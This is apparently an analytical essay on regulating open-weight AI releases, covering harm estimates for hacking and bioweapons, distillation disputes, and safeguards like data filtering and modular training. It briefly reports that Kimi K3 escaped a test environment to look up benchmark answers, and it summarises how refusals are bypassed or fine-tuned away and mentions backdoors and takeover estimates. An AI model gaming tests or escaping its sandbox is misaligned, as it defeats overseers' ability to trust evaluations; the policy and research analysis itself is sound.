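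The added harm from releasing a model also depends on how soon another developer would release an equally capable one. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, another developer might have published its equal within months. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese and American open models are about three months apart. If that gap applies, withholding a single model delays access to its capabilities by about three months, and a regulator should count only three months of added harm. A rule that binds every developer would cause a longer delay, if it could reach developers in China.

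### What open release is good for

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla signed the industry letter, but the prices are public and readers can check them.

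Some of this saving doesn't depend on open weights, since Z.ai could sell GLM cheaply while keeping the weights private. But publishing them lets any company with enough chips offer the same model, so no single seller can raise the price far above the cost of running it.

Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Kapoor and colleagues say open models may help smaller companies build products but are unlikely to make the highly concentrated chip market more competitive.

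A hospital or bank that runs an open model itself can use it on patients' or customers' records without sending those records to another company. Open weights also protect users from a provider's decisions because, as AISI notes, a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that its users already have. Anthropic's customers did not have this protection in June, when they lost access to Fable 5.

Open weights have helped research a good deal. Thinking Machines lists three findings about why refusals are so fragile: strings of text found by automatic search can bypass them, researchers can remove them by changing a single direction in the model's internal activity, and they depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Researchers could make these findings only because they had the weights. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment after a company would have retired a closed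 model. However, open weights don't give researchers access to the training data, which some research needs.

These benefits, like the risks, should be measured by what a release adds to what people already have. Existing open models stay available if a developer withholds a new one. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. A rule aimed at the most capable models would not affect them. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay, discussed below, similarly said that safety research had hardly used DeepSeek's full-sized R1 and relied on much smaller models instead. So the case for open weights in general is strong, but the benefit from publishing one very capable model is smaller and harder to measure.

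### A hacking case

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills, and no open model yet has them. The numbers below are invented, though those for criminal groups are loosely based on the PaperCut attacker, who took full control of 12 organisations. If each lost $500,000, one such campaign would do $6 million of harm.

| | Novices | Criminal groups | State-backed teams |
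|---|---|---|---|
| Number who try in a year | 5,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $6 million | $100 million |
| Chance of success without release | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| Chance with release, defenders slow | 1.1% | 40% | 91% |
| Chance with release, defenders quick | 0.1% | 5% | 85% |
| Added harm, defenders slow | $10 million | $180 million | $20 million |
| Added harm, defenders quick | none | −$30 million | −$100 million |

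Whether the release adds or prevents harm depends on how quickly organisations are assumed to install fixes. If defenders are slow, it adds $210 million of harm a year, mostly through criminal groups. If they use the model to find and fix flaws first, it prevents $130 million. The number of novice attackers has little effect on the total, since doubling it would add only $10 million.

The next most important factor is how the model compares with existing ones. If criminals could already succeed 35% of the time with earlier open models, the added harm they cause when defenders are slow would fall from $180 million to $30 million. If a rival would publish an equally capable model three months later, only about a quarter of the original $210 million can be attributed to this release.

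The benefits could outweigh losses of this size. GLM-5.2 saved AISI about $9 per task compared with Opus 4.6. At that rate, 23 million tasks a year, which isn't many for a widely used model, would save $210 million. But this figure overstates the benefit of the release, because existing open models or a cheap private service would have provided part of the saving. The losses would also fall on schools and hospitals that may never have used the model. On these assumptions, quick patching and help for slow defenders would be worth more than most restrictions.

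One large attack on a power grid or payment system would change the answer. If such an attack caused $10 billion in damage, raising its yearly chance by two percentage points would add $200 million to the expected yearly harm, as much as everything else in the slow case.

### A biological case

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate's training make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards were available. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than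 0.1 percentage points.

If a pandemic would kill 30 million people, raising its probability by exactly 0.1% adds 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33%, or some allowance for pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The table, which also assumes 30 million deaths, shows why.

| Serious attempts in a year | Chance of success rises by 1 in 100,000 | by 1 in 10,000 | by 1 in 1,000 |
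|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 deaths | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

Greenblatt says his estimate depends heavily on how many even slightly competent people would attempt an attack, and nobody has a good count. A commenter objected that terrorists have long had easier ways to kill many people and have seldom used them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but still found it hard to rule out a handful of serious attempts. The number of attempts might also rise after a release, because one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

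The change in the chance of success is nearly as hard to estimate. A laboratory can measure whether volunteers do better at a practical task with the model than without it, but no study could detect a rise of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of causing a pandemic. Laboratory studies can at most show whether the model gives significant help, and the regulator then has to decide based on a calculation whose other terms are guesses.

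The benefits of free release would have to be worth $100 billion to $1 trillion a year to match the cost in the middle of the table. Greenblatt gets this range by valuing each of his estimated 100,000 deaths a year at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights, compared with selling access to the same model, are that large. Quick defenders helped justify release in the hacking case, but they can't do so here as long as defences against a new virus take years.

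Yet Greenblatt does not think people worried about AI should campaign against such releases. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If open weights reduced that toll by even one part in 16,000, by helping outside researchers and raising public awareness, they would offset a year's 100,000 deaths. He calls this benefit uncertain and says he would not campaign for release either, because release would mean "paying a large tax in blood".

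The argument fails for anyone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely. Greenblatt accepts that it would also fail if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well. He also accepts that the benefit would shrink if closed companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Open weights might also increase the larger danger by helping more people build powerful systems.

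He thinks release probably becomes harmful on balance once a model can speed up AI research significantly (perhaps by half), or can copy itself and survive without human help. He is less confident, but expects the same of a model that can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. He would also object to a release that revealed important training advances competing developers did not yet know.

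## Deciding whether a model's origin should count

The formula for the added harm from a release has no term for what the model was trained on.

Two open-weight models could have the same abilities and refusals even if one was trained partly on Claude's outputs and the other on solutions written by hired experts. Either would be equally useful to a ransomware gang. If a regulator blocked only the model derived from Claude, the gang would download the other, and the public would lose a model without becoming any safer. Origin is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Alpaca was derived from a closed model and could do little harm, while a laboratory with enough computing power could build a dangerous model without using a closed one. A regulator can test directly what a model does, whereas tests for derivation still miss some derived models and flag some that weren't derived from closed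 ones.

Amodei accepts much of this. Discussing the misuse of open models in his July post for Anthropic, he wrote that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". He was referring to countries, but the safety testing he proposes would not take distillation into account either.

The argument has one gap, which is that a regulator never knows whether two models have the same abilities and safeguards. It knows only that they scored the same on the tests that were run, and a model's origin might be evidence of something those tests missed. There are also reasons to count origin that are unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

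### Origin as a warning sign

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that unauthorised distillation can reproduce a model's main capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". If so, a model's descent from a closed one is a sign that it may have strong abilities without matching safety work.

How much weight a model's origin deserves depends on what else the regulator knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of capable derived models have had too little safety work, compared with 30% of independent ones, and that a test for this is right 90% of the time. If a model of each kind passes, the chance that it has had too little safety work is 10% for the derived model and just under 5% for the other. Passing a second, independent test would lower the derived model's figure to about 1%. A model's origin could therefore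 justify testing it sooner or more thoroughly, but it is a poor reason to block a model that keeps passing.

Even this may give too much weight to a model's origin, since nobody has shown that derived models are less safe than others of equal ability. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether existing open models already offer the same help, before anyone adopts stronger measures on safety grounds. A developer's lack of any record of testing for dangerous abilities would be a better warning sign, and a regulator can ask about that without knowing which models the new one was derived from.

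Testing could miss some dangers entirely. Sequoia Capital, an investor, points out that having a model's weights is not enough to prove it has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Sequoia does not allege that Qwen or Kimi has one. But the possibility of a backdoor is a reason to care who trained a model, and a Chinese model built without any help from Claude would raise the same worry. That risk could justify keeping the model out of military systems and power stations while leaving everyone else free to download it.

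US officials have considered a rule based on a model's country of origin. In November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), three people told Reuters about a plan to make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, would have to do so. The plan would treat Chinese models the same whether they were developed independently or copied. Unless it also covered models trained on the outputs of Chinese ones, it would leave out Inkling, which an American company trained partly on outputs from Kimi, a Chinese model.

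### Deterrence, investment and chips

Restricting derived models might deter unauthorised copying, but only if the developer loses more from the penalty than it saved by copying. Blocking release is a weak penalty because the developer would lose publicity and any improvements outsiders might have made, but it would keep the model and could still sell access or give the weights to its government. Many of the losses would fall on people who wanted to download the model and had copied nothing. The rule would also encourage secrecy, since a developer that kept its derived model secret would escape the penalty.

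*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes sanctions on Chinese laboratories that commit "industrial-scale fraud", but not on distillation itself. These sanctions would penalize the copier but might not stop the copying. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert predicts that Chinese companies would probably continue despite legal penalties.

Protecting investment comes closer to justifying action against the model itself. Supporters of sanctions argue in Just Security that laboratories that extract capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work "erode the economic foundation" of American leadership. If Moonshot paid a fine but kept offering a cheap model partly copied from Claude, Anthropic would still lose customers to it.

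But a payment to Anthropic could compensate for the same loss while letting the public keep the model. The payment could also depend on how much the copying contributed, and the public evidence isn't enough to show that most of Kimi's ability came from Claude. The investment argument also has nothing to do with danger, since it would apply equally to a harmless derived model. Sokhansanj replies that free-riding does not justify excessive limits, because AI developers have themselves benefited from open-source software and published research.

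Amodei's main argument for a crackdown is that distillation, which takes less computing than training from scratch, lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. These developers are short of computing. Epoch AI reports that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. People disagree about how much distillation makes up for this. Lambert thinks it is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance, and Fedasiuk expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without halting it.

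Either way, this is a reason to close the accounts and punish the copying. Restricting release would do little for chip controls, because Moonshot and the Chinese government would still have the weights. But publication helps other Chinese laboratories, which can train on K3 and get some of Claude's help indirectly. A ban on American companies using the model would not prevent this, because it would not bind Moonshot in China.

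### Amodei's proposal to test every capable model

In the July post, Amodei bases the safety case and the case against distillation on different threats. He wants chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation to counter authoritarian governments, the threat he ranks first. To address misuse and poor alignment, he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment.

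The tests would apply to both open and closed models, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would be tested in the same way as Claude. Amodei speaks approvingly of industry proposals that would also ignore the country of origin and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The two cases overlap a little. Amodei notes that chip controls also help against misuse, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. A crackdown on distillation could have the same side effect.

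He did not say in July what should happen to a model that fails. In a June essay, quoted in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?*, he had proposed letting the government "block or deter deployment" when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He limited this power to four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism.

Applying the same test to open and closed models will produce different results. Suppose a model can write working attacks on hospital software, and its provider's filters catch nearly every request for such attacks. The model might reasonably pass as a paid service, but it should fail as a download, because users can run it without the filters and fine-tune away its refusals. Open developers would in practice face a stricter standard, whatever their models descend from. The difference in danger justifies that stricter standard, but the standard is also why open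 developers distrust the proposal.

The harder problem is making testing global, which Amodei says is necessary for it to work. He says even the Chinese government would have to agree, and thinks it might, since preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the US was planning a narrower, voluntary scheme for vetting models' hacking risks, which would leave out open-weight models altogether. A month later the White House still had not published the scheme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The exemption is harder to defend now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking.

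### Where distillation becomes misappropriation

The signatories of the letter that Nvidia published in July distinguish ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models. They place ordinary distillation in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. Amodei agreed with them that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should address concerns about distillation, but this agreement is limited because the signatories did not specify what counts as unlawful.

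A model's origin could count if making the model breached the closed model provider's terms. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, draws a similar line at the intent to extract abilities in violation of the terms "without the corresponding investment in research, compute, or safety infrastructure". The investment condition has odd results, because it might exempt Moonshot, which trained a very large model and did its own research, but not the students who built Alpaca.

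A rule based only on breach of a company's terms would cover a great deal of ordinary work. Lambert says companies have mostly not enforced these terms, and that he knows of only one prominent case before the Chinese ones in which corporate accounts were restricted. Sokhansanj objects that if every breach counts as theft, the concept "has no limiting principle".

CNAS (2026) draws the line at extracting capabilities on a large scale, through unauthorised access, to build models for a foreign adversary. Its definition of unauthorised access includes getting round a contractual control. Sokhansanj, Lambert and Fedasiuk focus instead on deception, such as false identities and tricks for evading a provider's blocks. The table applies each criterion to the same four cases.

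| Case | Breach of terms | Deceptive access | CNAS definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's use of Claude, as Anthropic describes it | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI's use of OpenAI's models | probably | no public evidence | no |
| Inkling's use of Kimi K2.5 | no known breach | no | no |
| An American model trained on text that a GPT-taught converter cleaned | unclear | no | no |

The last case is adapted from Lambert. A developer uses GPT to create training examples for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text, runs the small model on many documents, and trains a new model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious answer.

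A rule against using deception to gain access to closed models seems best. A provider can document the deception from its own records, and a start-up can tell in advance whether it would be breaking the rule. The rule would not depend on a model's origin. A developer that opened thousands of fake accounts did wrong even if it never trained on the answers, and the fraud does not show whether the model it later published is dangerous. The rule would also need to cover developers who knowingly buy transcripts that others collected by fraud, or brokers would do the copying instead.

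### Hypocrisy and self-interest

When Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories in February, one Reddit user joked that the tables had turned. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that authors had accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Mike Masnick (Techdirt, 2026) thinks that training on books is a form of reading, that training on a model's answers is a form of learning, and that "theft" is the wrong word for either.

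The comparison is uncomfortable for Anthropic, but it suggests a consistent rule. In Lichtenberg's account, the authors objected that Anthropic had taken pirated copies of books it could have bought and scanned. If the wrong lies in how a developer obtains its material, then pirating books and using fraudulent accounts are both wrong, but training on lawfully obtained books or outputs is not. Whether Kimi is dangerous is a separate question, and Anthropic could still be right about it even if its position on training material were hypocritical.

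American companies distil their rivals' models too. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he was asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. He answered that AI companies generally do this to each other, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether that was a yes, he said, "Partly." Lambert adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that his own institute, Ai2, distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones.

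Although these admissions do not excuse fraudulent access, they make it hard to justify restricting a model's release for being derived from a closed one, because an even-handed rule would apply to Olmo as well as Kimi.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants American open-model laboratories to be free to distil closed models. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), which draws on CNBC and TechCrunch, quotes him as saying "I would do nothing" about distillation and suggesting an "American distillation regime". He does not defend the use of stolen credentials. But he thinks closed laboratories overreach when they dictate how customers use the answers they receive, especially as the laboratories did not ask permission to train on human knowledge. He most fears a single company getting far ahead of all the others. Ben Thompson,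 an analyst quoted by Willison, has proposed a law along these lines that would make collecting training data fair use and, at least for US companies, prohibit terms of service that forbid distillation.

Tan adds that closed laboratories must still be able to charge enough of a price premium to stay in business, and calls the balance "a tightrope". Sequoia Capital proposes a more cautious version, in which closed laboratories would sell training rights to verified Western and allied companies, perhaps some time after each model's release. The laboratories would meter and audit the use, and could hold back the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities.

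Either plan would end the odd situation in which an American start-up may train a model on Kimi's outputs but not on Claude's. But a model distilled with permission is as dangerous as an equally capable one distilled without it, and only Sequoia's plan addresses that danger. The benefit would also spread beyond America, because Moonshot could train on anything the American laboratories published.

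Some critics suspect that Anthropic's safety argument is really a commercial one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others say tighter scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the largest companies. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) quotes a viral summary of Anthropic's position: "Guns are dangerous, so only I should be allowed to have them." Lambert accepts in Interconnects that Anthropic should try to protect its intellectual property, but thinks it should not ask the government to cement its position.

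The other side has interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi observes that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models but none is strong enough to develop its own chips. He adds that open models are vital to academic research, including his own. Y Combinator signed the industry letter. Interests on both sides are a reason to check claims, and Anthropic's prediction that distilled models will lack safeguards still needs checking.

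### Whether Anthropic opposes a ban in name only

In Masnick's summary of Amodei's post, Anthropic opposes a ban but wants the US to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He asks why distillation is on Amodei's list if testing catches dangerous abilities however a model acquired them. "The distillation crackdown adds nothing on safety," he writes. He largely exempts chip controls from this criticism because they predate the dispute and are not aimed at a business model.

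He is half right about distillation. A crackdown would add almost nothing to the safety of a properly tested model, but Amodei's stated purpose was to slow the Chinese state. Nor would it be a disguised ban, since Amodei asked for action against industrial-scale operations, and good open models can exist without them. Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek's advance of January 2025 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. Lambert has the more precise worry that, although no bill will literally ban open models, a vague one could create legal risks and paperwork that small developers cannot handle.

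Masnick's charge is stronger against mandatory testing. Combined with the power to block deployment that Amodei proposed in June, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on publishing any model that failed. Someone could support that ban on dangerous models and still oppose a ban on open weights as a category. Masnick also fears that compulsory testing would become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. Exempting less capable models would address much of this concern, and Thinking Machines, a start-up, managed to have Inkling tested. But a government could set the threshold for testing low enough to cover most useful open models, and Anthropic, which has released no open models, would lose nothing.

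"In name only" is therefore too strong a description of what Anthropic has asked for in public. The New York Times reported that Anthropic also pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. If that report is accurate, it supports Masnick's argument better than anything in the July post.

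## Reducing the danger without withholding the weights

A developer worried about what its model can do has options short of withholding the weights. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of them, make their safeguards harder to undo, or delay their release. These options also matter for Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, because open developers would find it easier to accept if they could change a model that failed and submit it again.

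| Measure | What it protects against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Users who strip out refusals and ask for facts | Facts the user supplies, and skills the model builds from harmless material |
| Confining dangerous knowledge to a part that can be left out | The same users, while the developer keeps a complete version | The same, plus theft of the complete version |
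| Training safeguards to resist fine-tuning | Casual tampering | Longer fine-tuning |
| Releasing in stages, to a few testers first | Faults that outsiders find before the public has the weights | Faults they miss, and leaks |
| Hosting the model before allowing downloads | Misuse that the provider can see and stop in the meantime | Everything after the download |

### Filtering the training data

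Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from ever learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list of biological terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then classifies the rest. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every document the word list had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

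The researchers measured the effect of filtering with harmless biology questions that were close to the dangerous kind. On the harder form of the test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which can accidentally undo other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge.

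That barrier is modest in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, or about $140 at the price Lambert assumed for slightly older chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents that, together with related data sets and tests, had cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore helps most against people who could not assemble such a collection, the same novices a biological model might otherwise help the most.

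An attacker can also skip the fine-tuning and paste a scientific paper into the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models an abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. This argument holds for a single fact, but is weaker for a long project in which the model has to combine many papers and correct the user's mistakes.

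These models were small and had never been tuned to follow instructions. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well at that size.

### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

*Deep Ignorance* also tested circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity but ordinary text does not. Circuit breaking is much cheaper than filtering because the developer does not have to retrain the model from scratch.

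Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until the model was fine-tuned, when it failed quickly even if the new training text was harmless. Unlike filtering, it stopped models from using an abstract in the prompt, and the two methods together resisted most attacks best. None of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

A developer can reasonably add circuit breaking to a filtered model, but circuit breaking should not count for much when deciding whether to publish an unfiltered one.

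### Modular training

Filtering has a commercial cost, because a vaccine laboratory may want the virology that a developer removed. The developer could train one model with that material and one without, but few developers could afford to train a frontier model twice.

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei pointed to modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. He added the next day that Anthropic had taken part in the research. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the research company AE Studio, describes the method, called GRAM.

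1. Before training starts, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. The groups for one subject, such as virology, make up its module.
2. The developer labels the training text by subject.
3. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training then changes the module more often than the general weights, which the developer sometimes freezes altogether. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module.
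4. When the model trains on general text, the developer occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
5. After training, the developer deletes the virology module from any copy that should not have the knowledge.

For an open release, the last step has to delete the module, since anyone with the weights could turn a disabled one back on.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. They scored the model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 0.5 on virology means the stripped model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

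Deleting a GRAM module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it held up about as well against fine-tuning. When another method tried to erase the knowledge from a finished model, fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. One GRAM training run replaced five separate runs on filtered data.

GRAM beat filtering when the researchers removed half of the labels. With filtering, the whole model trains on any virology that was not labelled. GRAM keeps all the modules on for unlabelled text, and the virology module still absorbs much of the virology in it. This could matter a great deal, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. However, the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to keep missing the same kinds of document.

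They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. After they deleted the virology module, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size at virology. That is encouraging, but a regulator cares about what the published model can do, and the larger stripped models were still better at virology than the smaller ones.

With full labels, the public would get roughly the model that filtering would have produced. The developer would also have a complete version to sell to vetted customers, which would make it cheaper to leave the dangerous parts out of the download. It could publish a withheld module later, once defences were adequate.

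Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. The method has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be". It also has to be built in from the start of training, so Moonshot could not apply it to K3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a very large model in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that its new model was getting steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

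Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push AI hacking ability beyond that of any existing model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It may also have had other motives. Washington was accusing it of distillation, and a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The scores below are from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

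| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57 points on K3. Filtering took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

Filtering also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which sounds more impressive. But an attacker can try again. If all the tasks were equally hard, these scores would mean that a single attempt succeeds 54% of the time without the cuts and 43% with them. Five attempts with the filtered model would then succeed more often than three with the unfiltered one. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help somewhat less than this.)

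Filtering probably did so much less here than in biology for several reasons. Writing an exploit is mostly a matter of reading code closely, working out what it does in unusual conditions and debugging the result, and Moonshot kept the training that teaches these skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, and hacking depends only partly on such facts. Moonshot's test also gives the model the source code and a hint, the sort of facts a filter might have kept from it.

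Moonshot also made the cuts late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The 9.5 points are a fair measure of what Moonshot did, but a model whose training data was filtered from the start might do worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro.

According to Moonshot, the cuts kept K3.1 Pro's score just below that of DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have exceeded. On that test, the release added little to what people could already download. But even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

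The accounts of the release mention no test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. It would probably take little, since the model can already solve four tasks in five and security write-ups are easy to find. Still, Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison, and a regulator could make it part of any test before release.

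### Filtering a derived model

Even if the developer removes dangerous material from the web pages used to train a derived model, the model may learn the same material from its teacher's answers. But the developer chooses the prompts, so it knows what each answer is about and can avoid asking about viruses.

Filtering the distillation data should work for facts. O'Brien and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), who distilled small student models on filtered data and found that the students lacked the unwanted ability and were hard to retrain. But the students had at most 500 million weights, and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

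Skills are harder to filter out of a teacher's answers. For example, Claude might explain how to repair a program that writes past the end of a memory buffer. A student model that learns to spot this mistake has learned part of what an attacker needs, even though the answer contains no attack. A filter strict enough to remove such answers would also remove much of the coding help that made Claude worth copying.

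*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with a similar result. Student models trained on coding and defensive security work did better when they saw the teacher's exact reasoning than when they saw only summaries. OpenAI treats this as a danger because skill in defence carries over to attack. It has an interest in that conclusion, since hiding the reasoning also protects its business, and O’Shei does not say whether the students were tested on attacks. If OpenAI is right, the teacher's owner can reduce what leaks by showing only summaries. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that paying customers need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong.

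Nobody seems to have trained one student model on all of a strong teacher's answers and another on a filtered set, then compared their hacking skills before and after fine-tuning. K3.1 Pro comes closest to this comparison, since K3 probably derives from Claude to some degree. But Moonshot has not said how much of the material it removed came from another model, or how much it kept.

### Hosted access and staged release

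Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for about 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. During that time the company could watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model.

Outsiders could test it too, as UK AISI and CAISI did with K3, but other findings came too late. Constantin reports that K3 drew attention in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro in December, a month after the model became available to download.

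A longer hosted period would catch more of these problems, with little inconvenience to users who are happy with the hosted version. But it cannot show what people will do with a modified copy, because they have no copy to modify. An attacker who expects the weights in two weeks also has good reason to wait, so a hosted period without incidents is weak evidence that the model is safe to publish.

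Releasing the weights in stages deals with the first problem. The developer first gives them to a few trusted testers, who remove the refusals, fine-tune the model for the worst case and report what it can do. This adds some risk of a leak, which the developer can reduce by having the testers work on the developer's machines.

Either kind of delay protects the public only if a bad result can stop the release. When Moonshot launched the hosted version of K3.1 Pro, outsiders had not yet tested the model, but the company promised that same day to release the weights by 4 November.

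## Finding a legal ground for a restriction

A bad test result stops a release only if the developer decides to hold back the weights or somebody has the legal power to force it to. Anthropic could sue over the copying of its model. A government could punish the company that copied it or regulate the release of models directly. Most of the measures proposed against distillation are lawsuits or punishments for copying, which would leave a published model free to circulate.

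### Claims the closed model's owner could bring

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, and everyone who opens an account agrees to them. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers contract the strongest legal theory in most distillation cases. Giving a false name doesn't cancel the contract, but Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the account.

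A contract binds only the parties to it. A programmer who downloads Kimi K3 accepts Moonshot's licence but promises Anthropic nothing. The same is true of Hugging Face, which hosts the file. If Moonshot bought transcripts from a broker, Anthropic might have no contract with Moonshot covering them, and would then have to argue that Moonshot induced the broker to break its contract with Anthropic.

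Even a claim against a customer could fail. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley observed that AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking these terms but had never sued for money or an injunction. They doubt that courts would enforce the terms, because copyright mostly does not protect model outputs and weights, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

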